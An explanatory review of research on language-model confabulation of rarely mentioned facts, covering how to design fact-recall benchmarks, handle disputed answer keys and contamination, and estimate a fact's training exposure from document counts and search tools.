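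Many models can reject a false subject when asked directly whether it exists, then supply details about it when a question assumes that it is real. So an invented detail doesn't prove that the model found the name familiar. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception to this pattern. It was wrong on 7.4% of the existence questions but only 1.3% of the date questions about the same entities.

Jung and Gonen propose using invented subjects as a stand-in for rare real ones, which seems to conflict with the results of Fan and colleagues. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented subjects had a correlation of 0.76 with those on rare subjects, compared with 0.32 for common ones. This shows only that combinations with more abstention on invented subjects tend to have more on rare ones, and models could still abstain less on rare subjects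 overall. Tests with invented subjects are therefore useful for comparing models, but they may underestimate how often a model confabulates about rare real subjects.

Recognition doesn't always lead to an answer. When models abstained on common concepts, they were more likely to treat the concept as real and say that the attribute didn't apply or that they couldn't determine it than when they abstained on invented ones. In *Beyond Questions*, which asks models to list everything they know about a subject, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people with Wikipedia articles, compared with at most 16 out of 100 in any other category. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model cautious about people. GPT-5.4 produced statements about 22 of 100 non-existent entities, while Llama 4 Scout did so for 91.

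### Which attributes are easiest to invent

When a model doesn't recognise a subject, its chance of inventing an answer also depends on which attribute it is asked for. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connect this to how a model represents relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country.

A model represents each name internally as a vector, a long list of numbers. For some relations, a single calculation turns the vector of almost any subject into something close to the vector of the right answer:

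predicted answer = W × subject + b

Here W is a matrix (a grid of numbers) and b is a vector, and both stay the same for every subject. Relations that fit this formula well are called linear. To measure the fit, Lu and colleagues worked out W and b from three-quarters of their examples. They then tested the formula on the rest, measuring how much closer in direction the predicted answer was to the true answer than the subject was. A landmark's country scored 0.94 and a star's constellation 0.92, while a person's father scored 0.69 and a company's chief executive 0.62.

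Lu and colleagues then asked four models about made-up subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. The more linear the relation, the more often a model answered instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For example, one model placed the fictional Tedoso Hall in the United States. They suggest that the formula gives the model a plausible country for any landmark, even one it has never seen, but that the model has no such shortcut for a chief executive.

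This is only a correlation across 15 relations, and some of it has a simpler possible explanation. Linear relations may tend to have fewer possible answers, which makes guessing easier. Linearity still helped to predict invention when the researchers controlled for simple measures of this, but they couldn't fully separate the two effects.

On real subjects, models gave more correct answers for linear relations, and their wrong answers were also more plausible. For less linear relations, they more often named things that don't exist. When asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, one model answered "Salomon Menuhin", but no public figure of that name appears to exist. The model had apparently identified Menuhin as a famous person and generated a name to fit.

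A dedicatee is usually a person, like a father or a chief executive. If the pattern extends to dedications, which Lu and colleagues didn't test, models should refuse relatively often when they don't recognise the book. The Menuhin example suggests that they may invent a suitable name when they do recognise it.

### Whether models confabulate most on low-salience facts

Whether models confabulate most on low-salience facts depends on the measure, even if we use a subject's obscurity as a rough proxy for how rarely text states a fact about it. The results for Llama 3 8B show why. The table below applies the refusal rates of the copy trained on unassociated errors to the shares of correct and wrong answers for the least and most popular subjects. We assume those rates are the same for both groups of subjects, so the figures are only illustrative.

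| Per 100 questions | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before refusal training | 95 | 48 |
| Wrong answers after refusal training | 17.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct answers after refusal training | 3.5 | 36.7 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 83% | 31% |
| Hallucination rate | 18% | 26% |

Before refusal training, the model is wrong about twice as often on obscure subjects as on popular ones. Afterwards, it gives nearly the same number of wrong answers per 100 questions on both. When it does answer, it is still far more likely to be wrong about an obscure subject, because it gets so few of those questions right. But the hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers, is higher for popular subjects. About 10 of the 16 remaining errors on popular subjects are associated errors, which the training mostly failed to remove.

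The total number of errors depends on what people ask. If 900 of 1,000 questions were about the most popular subjects and 100 about the least popular, the untrained model would make about 430 errors on the first group and 95 on the second. Most of the false answers people saw would then be about familiar subjects, even though the error rate was twice as high for obscure ones.

In *Beyond Questions*, a smaller share of GPT-5.4's statements were correct for popular entities than for less popular ones, but the number of facts requested may explain this better than familiarity itself. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In a separate experiment that varied this number, asking GPT-5.4 for more facts lowered the share of its statements that the reference sources supported from 66% to between 52% and 55%. A longer list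 probably forces the model past widely repeated facts and into rarer ones, where it is less reliable. If so, the result supports the claim about low-salience facts.

The scoring may also understate a model's accuracy on popular subjects. The reference material for each entity was its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, and a true statement that appeared in none of them counted against the model. Twenty pages probably cover a smaller share of what people have written about a famous subject than about an obscure one.

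Most of this evidence groups questions by how well known the subject is rather than by how often the fact appears in text. Li's comparison of names and founding years separates the two, but it measures what models recognise, not how often they invent an answer.

In the main test in *HALLUHARD*, models answered open-ended research questions and had to cite a source for each factual claim. Without web search, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 cited a missing or incorrectly described source for 28% of its claims, but 74% of its claims lacked support in the source it cited. So for at least 45% of its claims, the model must have cited a real paper that didn't fully support them. Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because many web pages repeat a paper's title, while its detailed findings usually appear only in the full text.

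The claim about low-salience facts would predict this, but a finding is also more complicated than a title, and the grading counted a claim as unsupported if any part of it was. A cleaner test would use only famous subjects, compare attributes that often appear in text with ones that seldom do, and let the model abstain. Scalzi's question about his dedication concerns an attribute that seldom appears, but few studies have included enough such questions to measure a rate.

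## Choosing the facts and writing the questions

Scalzi already knew who his book was dedicated to, so he could mark the chatbots' answers himself. A researcher who wants to measure how often a model gets such facts wrong needs hundreds of questions, and faults are much harder to spot in a set that size. Each question should meet six requirements:

| Requirement | Good question | Poor question |
|---|---|---|
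| One correct answer | Who is the first author of *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*? | In what year did Ian Goodfellow publish his paper on generative adversarial networks? |
| An authoritative source | Who is *The Consuming Fire* dedicated to? | How many stars per hour could the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classify by 1913? |
| Stability over time | Which university gave the biologist David Hibbett his bachelor's degree? | Which university does David Hibbett work for? |
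| No derivation from other facts | When was the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born? | What was the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry? |
| A low chance of a lucky guess | Who did Chinua Achebe dedicate *Hopes and Impediments* to? | Who is this novel dedicated to? (Answer: "my wife") |
| No confusion with namesakes | What is the title of the doctoral thesis of Wei Zhang, the MIT mathematics professor? | What is the title of Wei Zhang's doctoral thesis? |

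The Goodfellow question is ambiguous because he and his colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the same paper often appears in several venues in different years, so it is safer to ask for its first author than its date. Numerical answers need a stated tolerance. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) asks for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

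The expected answer about Cannon was 200 stars an hour. One model replied that she could classify three a minute, or 180 an hour, and an automatic grader gave inconsistent verdicts when run ten times on that type of reply. It is hard to think of a record that would show which figure is right.

People change jobs, so a question about someone's employer needs a date, and even then the reference answer may be wrong. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) checked a sample of their reference answers against primary sources. They found few errors, typically in the years of an affiliation.

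A model can work out the age gap between Watts and Terry from their birth dates, which are much easier to find than the gap itself. The wording of a question can also give the answer away. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) asked models which court had decided a case and included the case's citation in the question, such as "466 U.S. 668". The "U.S." stands for the *U.S. Reports*, which publishes only Supreme Court decisions, so anyone who knows the abbreviation can answer without knowing the case.

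To distinguish people who share a name, Li and Shi add a clause giving the person's role, employer and field, but never their works or any dates. The grader must ignore any part of the reply that repeats this clause. In a check on 11 people, they added the name of a tool or method each person had created. Under an earlier scoring rule, this seemed to make models recognise the person more often, but the models were only repeating the clue. The effect disappeared when the grader gave no credit for repetition.

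### Why "to my wife" is a poor answer

If a fifth of the dedications in a test were to the author's wife, a model that always answered "his wife" would score 20% without knowing anything about the books. For a model that always guesses when it doesn't know, the share of facts it knows is:

share known = (share correct − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly would know only 25% of the facts if blind guesses succeeded 20% of the time, but about 39% if they succeeded 1% of the time. Researchers rarely know the guessing rate precisely, so it is better to leave out guessable questions than to correct the score for guessing.

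Using the wife's name as the answer doesn't prevent guessing, because a model may know who the author married and guess that the book is dedicated to her. It also makes grading harder, because if the book says only "to my wife" and the model gives a name, someone has to find out who the author's wife was at the time. Michael Thelwell, to whom Achebe dedicated *Hopes and Impediments*, is a much better answer. Nothing in the book's title or subject suggests him, and the grader only has to check whether the reply names him.

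Questions with few possible answers have the same weakness. Dahl and colleagues asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed an earlier decision, which random guessing would get right about half the time. They also asked whether cases existed. The main test used only real cases, so the models did well partly because they tended to answer yes for any case.

Asking which justice wrote a Supreme Court opinion is better, but Meta's Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often, and Google's PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean. A model that gives one answer too often will get some questions right by luck.

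Asking the same question several times doesn't reliably expose a guess. When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 three times who wrote *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, a title it had invented, it named Hillier and Lieberman every time. Its answers were consistent because the invented title suggested a plausible answer, since Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

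### Building a balanced set

A set of individually good questions can still be a poor sample. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of the 4,326 questions in the original SimpleQA asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. A third of the answers were dates, so a model bad at dates would have looked bad at facts in general.

The simplest remedy is to draw entities at random from a large catalogue, such as a library's, and ask the same few questions about each. This also removes the need for a model to write the questions, which helps because models prompted for hard questions mostly write easy ones.

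When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues instead preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but its scores then don't measure how often models are wrong about obscure facts in general. This method also puts those three models at a disadvantage against any model that wasn't used in the selection.

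They also removed 809 questions to respect the wishes of the source pages' publishers, who restrict how AI developers use their sites. This probably makes the test fairer too, because a model has little chance of learning a fact if only a few websites state it and the developer leaves those sites out of the training data.

### Scholarly references

Researchers have tested several kinds of fact that come with ready-made records:

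| Kind of fact | Where to check it | How to estimate how well known the subject is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of papers | Publisher's page | Citation count | Several versions, guessable years |
| Details of court cases | Official reports | Citations in later cases | Few possible courts and judges |
| Details of a person's life | Degree records, the thesis itself | No single good measure | Namesakes, changing jobs |
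| Book dedications | The printed book | Page views, number of reviews | Spouses, later editions |

Agrawal and colleagues' study of invented references is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 they asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer-science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact wording found nothing. The results matched each of four human experts' judgments on at least 99 of 100 titles. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for one version of Llama 2.

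In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) related accuracy to citation counts. He asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, the similarity between the generated record and the true one rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75).

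Niimi describes two thresholds, one at around 90 citations, where GPT-4.1 begins to move from making up details to recalling them, and one at 1,248, from which its records are almost perfect. The change is more gradual than "threshold" suggests. On a scale where the least similar record scores 0 and the most similar scores 1, his fitted curve passes 0.5 at 90 citations and reaches only about 0.8 at 1,248.

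The model also chose the papers itself, and half of them had more than about 800 citations. GPT-4.1 brought up the few obscure papers in the sample unprompted, so it would probably do worse on obscure papers someone else picked. It would be better to draw papers at random from each range of citation counts and ask for specific details.

References are useful because one paper supplies both well-known and little-known facts. In Niimi's data, accuracy for titles and first authors began to rise at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. Niimi attributes this to people rarely mentioning co-authors and journals outside a reference list. Other studies partly agree. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), earlier work consistently found titles to be the most accurate detail and DOIs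 the least.

For publication years, however, Niimi found no relationship between a paper's citation count and whether GPT-4.1 gave the right year. He suggests that the model estimates the year from when the topic was popular. His analysis may understate the relationship because it covered only the 68 partly wrong records, leaving out papers the model got entirely right. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), models got years right about as often as titles, in 27–41% of cases, while two of them got the authors right less than 10% of the time. Recent papers on a topic are mostly from the same few years, so a year is much easier to guess than a list of names.

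### Court cases

Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts, so the models could not choose their own subjects. They asked four models direct questions about details such as the citation, the court and who wrote the opinion. Error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Errors were most common for cases from the lowest courts. Among Supreme Court cases, the error rate fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth, as measured by how later cases cite them.

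Those models are long out of date. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched case citations fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

Here too the models chose which cases to cite. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and its median case had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o version. GPT-4o was therefore more accurate on harder material, and the drop from 25% to 1.23% probably understates the improvement. It is less clear why GPT-5.1 did worse.

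Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) report much worse results in *LegalCiteBench*. They described a legal problem taken from a real court opinion and asked 21 models, without search, for the cases the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. But these questions don't meet the requirement of one correct answer, because different cases can support the same legal point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the court's list is not the only acceptable one. A model could therefore score low even if some of the other cases it named were real and relevant.

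Statutes give almost the opposite result. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, 13 proprietary models answering from memory cited almost no sections that didn't exist, while the open model GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations. This measure checks only that a section exists. Sections usually run in sequence, so a model that names a real law and guesses a low number will nearly always cite a real section. Consistent with this, 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and only 18% gave a real law a section it lacks. The low rate of invented citations is good for lawyers, but it is weak evidence that models know what each section says.

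### People and their biographies

For *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher in Stockholm who has no known namesakes, asked language models for his own biography and counted the false statements. Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made no errors, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B made at least ten.

Many of the errors were about rarely mentioned facts. He finished his doctorate at Rennes in 2008 under Jean-Marc Jézéquel, but models gave the year as 2007 or 2009, or named the wrong university or supervisor. The wrong years were close to the right one, which suggests that a model could estimate the date from the rest of his career. A question about his supervisor would therefore be a better test.

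The ranking isn't very informative because Monperrus didn't adjust for length, so a model can avoid errors by saying very little. GPT-5-nano's biography contained no errors, but it was also the shortest. The longest, by GPT-OSS 20B, was about eight times as long. Asking every model the same ten questions would remove the length problem, and asking about a few hundred researchers would show whether the results hold for other people. Only Monperrus can check some of the facts about him, such as whether photography is one of his hobbies.

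Li and Shi measured recognition on a much larger scale with a score called NameRank, released in July 2026. They asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, and invited them to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognise the name. The score is the share of models that gave at least one specific, correct fact that they couldn't have guessed or taken from the question. These are some of the averages:

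| Group | NameRank |
|---|---|
| Listed authors of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |

An impressive achievement is therefore a poor guide to whether models will recognise someone. Citation counts aren't much better, as they explained only about a fifth of the variation in recognition among researchers. Measuring recognition directly is a more reliable way to find obscure people than judging from their CVs.

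NameRank doesn't measure knowledge of any particular fact, because it doesn't specify which fact the model should give. Li and Shi rejected questions about single facts because a model may have learned a lot about a person and still miss the one detail in the question. A test of low-salience facts is meant to find such cases, so it works best with both open questions and questions about single facts.

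There seems to be no systematic study of what models know about book dedications. *Speak, Memory* (2023) comes closest. It tested which works of fiction GPT-4 and ChatGPT had memorised by having them fill in names missing from passages, and found that the more popular a book was on the web, the better the models had memorised it. But a model that has memorised a novel may still not know who it was dedicated to, because many online copies of the text may leave out the dedication page.

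### Control questions

A wrong answer about a dedication could mean that the model lacks that detail or that it was never trained on text about the book. To tell which, a test should pair each rarely mentioned fact with a well-known fact about the same entity. For *The Consuming Fire*, the researcher could ask who wrote it and, in a separate conversation, who it is dedicated to. A model that names Scalzi but gets the dedicatee wrong has some information about the book but lacks that detail. If it gets both wrong, it probably has no information about the book.

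The two facts should have the same type of answer, and here both are people's names. Comparing a dedicatee with a publication year would mix the effect of rarity with the effect of question type. Lu and colleagues' results on invented subjects suggest that this matters, because how readily models answered depended on the kind of fact.

The test should also ask identically worded questions about invented entities that match the real ones in style. These show how often the model answers when there is nothing to know. Suppose a model names a dedicatee for 70 of 100 obscure real books and for 60 of 100 invented ones. Most of its answers about the real books could then be guesses, so the researcher should be cautious about treating them as evidence of knowledge.

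*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, November 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Wang and Song paired each of 995 public figures with up to four control names, one of which was a synthetic name matched for region and gender. They then showed three models each name on its own, told them not to guess, and asked whether they recognised a specific real person. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5.1% of the synthetic names, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9%.

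Some of those claims may be true. Wang and Song rejected a control name only if it belonged to someone with at least ten links in Wikidata, the database that connects Wikipedia's language editions, so a "synthetic" name could still belong to a minor footballer. It is harder to be sure that an invented person doesn't exist than that an invented book doesn't, because almost any plausible name belongs to someone. Researchers should search for each invented name or title before using it, which is fairly easy for book titles with a library catalogue.

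A control name can also be too close to a real one. When Wang and Song changed one letter in a famous person's name, the models connected the altered name with that person in 66–95% of cases. They probably treated it as a misspelling, which is often reasonable. A made-up title that differs from a bestseller's by one letter would therefore test how a model handles typing errors.

A model's claim to recognize something is much less reliable evidence of knowledge than the facts it can state. Li and Shi put invented people and tools through the same procedure as real ones. The invented ones scored 0.02 or less, because a model had to state something correct to earn credit. Invented papers scored 0.06, since a descriptive title lets a model guess the content.

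Li and Shi also asked models which of two entities they recognised better. The answers correlated with how widely other models knew each name, but hardly at all with what the model itself could say about each entity. A control question should therefore always ask for a fact, not just whether the model knows the subject.

### Disagreeing sources and errors in the answer key

In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues published 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The researchers searched web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, found pairs that contradicted each other, and kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers.

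The best of 32 models, Kimi-K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one answer to another 45.3%. If the answer key had listed just one version, a model that gave the other would have been marked as confabulating even though it was repeating a published source. Models were more likely to recall the version that more documents supported, so a key that listed only the less common version would cause the most of these errors.

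These facts may be less rare than Pan and colleagues suggest. The three strongest models gave at least one accepted answer and no wrong ones about 97–98% of the time, and Mother Teresa's birthday is widely known. But the problem is likely to be worse for truly rare facts. When only three pages mention a museum's opening year, a mistake on one of them makes a third of the evidence wrong.

Haas and colleagues found many such problems in SimpleQA. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left. They dropped 101 because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed, and another 44 because sources gave numbers more than 5% apart. Together, these made up 12% of the questions, four times the 3% error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated for the original set.

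The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues checked different things and had already favoured questions that three leading models got wrong. That preference probably raised the share of faulty questions, since even a model that knows the fact will be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

Bad keys have a visible effect on scores. Removing the disputed questions and adding acceptable ranges for numbers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model hadn't changed. (The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those it attempted.)

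Wrong answers that several models share can reveal errors in the answer key. If four models from different developers all give the same dedicatee and the key lists someone else, the researcher should check the book. The researcher should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct. Otherwise every correction will favour the models, and answers that happen to match an error in the key will still count as correct.

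### Public and private questions

Publishing a question and its answer can make the question a poor test of later models, a problem called contamination. Suppose five documents in a training set name a book's dedicatee, and ten websites then copy a benchmark that includes the answer. A later model could see the fact three times as often. It would get the question right, but this would no longer indicate how well it knows dedications in general. Rarely mentioned facts are especially vulnerable to contamination because they start with so few mentions.

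Famous examples are affected most. The title of Adam Kalai's dissertation was a good test item until his paper on hallucination became widely read. Articles about the paper now repeat the question, and some probably give the answer. Scalzi's post has probably done the same for *The Consuming Fire*. Both questions still work for models trained before those texts appeared, but researchers should leave them out of tests of newer models.

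Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model has trained on a particular test. *Speak, Memory* makes this point about GPT-4 and concludes that only open models with known training sources would solve the problem. With such a model, a researcher can search the training text for the questions.

Keeping the questions private prevents most leaks, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the answer key or repeating the test on new models. Haas and colleagues could correct SimpleQA only because OpenAI had published it. The questions also don't stay completely private, because anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's service has to send the developer the questions. The developer may keep them, depending on its terms, though it doesn't receive the answers.

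Regenerating the questions is often a better compromise. The researcher publishes the method and the catalogue, then draws a new random sample of books or court cases for each round of testing. This works especially well for rarely mentioned facts, because there are millions of them and one template can produce thousands of questions. Because the samples will differ a little in difficulty, researchers should also run older models on each new one. Someone still has to check every new answer, which for dedications means opening several hundred books.

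Test makers can also detect contamination by publishing a random half of the questions and keeping the other half private. A model that hasn't seen the published questions should do about equally well on both halves. If each half has 500 questions and a model gets 50% right on the public half but 40% on the private half, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The private score is then the better estimate of what the model knows.

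## Estimating how often a fact was seen, and what that predicts

A good set of questions shows how often a model is wrong, but not whether it is wrong because the facts are rare. To find that out, a researcher has to estimate each fact's exposure count. There are four common ways to do this, from crude to precise:

| Estimate | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page views or citations of the entity | A free lookup | Measures readers' interest, not training text |
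| Documents that mention the entity | The training text | Gives every fact about the entity the same figure |
| Documents that mention both entity and value | The training text, and the names people use for both | Many of the documents don't state the fact |
| Documents that state the fact | All of the above, and someone to read the documents | Slow for anything but rare facts |

Page views and entity mentions can rank novels by how well known they are, but they can't distinguish a rarely mentioned fact from a famous one about the same book.

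### Counting documents that mention both names

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues carried out the founding study of this kind, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023, first released in 2022). They took questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

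A plain text search for "Dante" would miss documents that call the poet Alighieri and would include ones about other people named Dante. The researchers instead used an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a text to an entry in a database. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

They dropped any question whose two entities never appeared together, assuming that the linker had made a mistake. That is reasonable for quiz questions, but the same filter would remove many of the facts that a study of rarely mentioned facts is meant to test.

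To check the method, they read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% were partly relevant, such as a page that names the architect of the Chrysler Building but doesn't mention that it was the world's tallest brick building in 1930.

A joint count is therefore about three times too high on average. This hardly matters for a fact with 3,000 joint mentions, since about 1,000 documents will state it. But if a fact has three joint mentions and each has a one-in-three chance of stating it, there is a 30% chance that none of them does.

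The counts still predicted accuracy well. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern.

Kandpal and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that questions about rare facts are simply harder. They took Natural Questions items that five people had each answered with the background text in front of them, and compared each person's answer with the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest joint documents, so the questions weren't confusing, though this doesn't show that people know rare facts from memory.

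A retraining experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document that mentioned both entities (about 30% of C4 in total), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents.

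On questions with few relevant documents, the two models scored about the same, because the first model already got most of them wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents cause a model to learn common facts, but it shows little about rare ones. Deleting every page that mentions Dante and Florence also removes a lot of other text about Dante, which may explain part of the drop.

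Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer. Both counts predicted accuracy overall. But among questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. This is a strong reason not to use an entity's popularity as a substitute for how often a model saw a fact when testing rarely mentioned facts.

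### Searching open training text

A few developers publish their training text, including the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models. Researchers can now search such text in a fraction of a second. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes 5 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models read) from four public collections, including C4 and Dolma, the collection the institute assembled for OLMo.

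The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Everything that starts with "ana" is in one block, so a program can count its two occurrences by finding the first and last entries of the block. In a text of a trillion tokens, it can find each end in about 40 steps, because every step halves the part of the list left to search.

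Infini-gram counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase is. It can also find documents that contain several phrases, such as a book's title and a person's name. Researchers can search several collections on a public website, so they can check a few facts without special equipment. The index is large, at 7 bytes per token. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index, which makes it practical to search larger collections.

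*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction, tracing a model's output back to its training text. When a model makes up a dedication, this might show where the wrong name came from.

These tools search for exact strings, so they have the same problems as a plain text search for Dante. A search for "consuming fire" will find a lot of religious writing, because the Bible describes God that way.

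*LMEnt* measured how much this matters on English Wikipedia. It labelled every passage with the entities mentioned there, using hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. Searching by label found more correct passages than string search for 66–80% of 1,000 sampled entities.

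Adding alternative names to a string search made its results less accurate. As the researchers looked at more results per entity, the share that were correct stayed above 97% for the label search. It fell to 84% for an exact full-name search and to 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included every known alias. Without labels, searching for full names and reading the results is probably best.

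### When the training text is secret

For most commercial models, researchers can't count how often a fact appeared in the training data, so they have to use substitutes. The easiest to obtain is Wikipedia page views. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used them for PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions that later studies have often reused. They generated the questions from Wikidata, using 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation.

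The correlation between an entity's page views (on a logarithmic scale) and whether a model answered correctly ranged from about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for a version of GPT-3. Even a correlation of 0.4 explains only about a sixth of the variation. Page views predicted correctness least well for relations such as country and sport, where a model can often guess the answer from the entity's name.

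PopQA is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still often use page views to estimate exposure. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested how well the two match in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training text, which took 16 machines seven days. They then drew 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and products, and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest.

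They also had the model estimate popularity, either by scoring each entity from 0 to 1,000 or by choosing the more popular of two entities. A statistical method turned those choices into a ranking. The table shows how strongly each estimate correlated with the number of mentions, averaged across the five types. The last two rows are for the larger OLMo model, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Estimate | All entities | Fewest mentions | Most mentions |
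|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Model's scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Model's comparisons | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Page views distinguish famous entities from obscure ones but are almost useless for ranking obscure entities by number of mentions. Leaving out the middle of the range probably makes the figures for all entities too high, because the two extremes are easy to tell apart. The figures within each group are probably too low, since the entities in a group differ less.

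The model's comparisons are the best of the three, but 0.31 is still weak, and the method took millions of prompts. It also estimates how often an entity is mentioned, not how often a fact is. This fits Li and Shi's finding that a model's judgement of which entity it recognises better is a poor guide to what it can state about either.

Another substitute is to count in a public collection and assume the secret one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3, scaling up counts from the OpenWebText collection because GPT-3's training text was larger. They had some reason to expect this to work, because when they ranked TriviaQA questions by joint mentions in five collections, the rankings correlated with each other at 0.87–0.97.

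But TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 joint mentions. Collections that agree about those may still disagree about a fact with two mentions, where one extra web page makes a large difference. And if no document in the public collection names a dedicatee, multiplying the count to account for a larger secret collection still gives an estimate of zero.

### What the counts predict in newer studies

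*LMEnt* found that joint mentions predict accuracy better than page views do. It tested this on a small model trained only on the labelled Wikipedia text, which allowed an exact comparison of counts and answers. Joint mentions also predicted accuracy better than mentions of either entity alone, and they were the best predictor for models trained on much broader text too.

The small, billion-parameter model answered 7.4% of the PopQA questions correctly. Among questions whose two entities often appeared together, it answered 66% correctly.

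*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. It also counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared together in the model's training text. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

The 0.93 isn't comparable to PopQA's 0.4. It seems to describe averages over many facts of similar frequency, which removes most of the noise, whereas Mallen and colleagues used individual right and wrong answers. Similarly, age predicts the death rate of a large group very well but not when a particular person will die.

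The researchers also tested how well counts predict individual answers. For each language, they looked for the cut-off that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't:

| Language | Best cut-off (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled despite being below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
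| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

Even for the English facts, using the cut-off was only slightly more accurate than predicting success every time, because the model recalled about 80% of them.

The model recalled many facts that were rare in other languages, and it seems to have learned them mainly from English. A fact may appear in only a few Arabic documents but in thousands of English ones, and the model can sometimes use what it learned in English to answer in Arabic, especially if the answer is a name. A count in one language can therefore seriously understate a model's exposure. The French and Spanish counts have a further problem, because a pair such as "France" and "Paris" is spelled the same in English.

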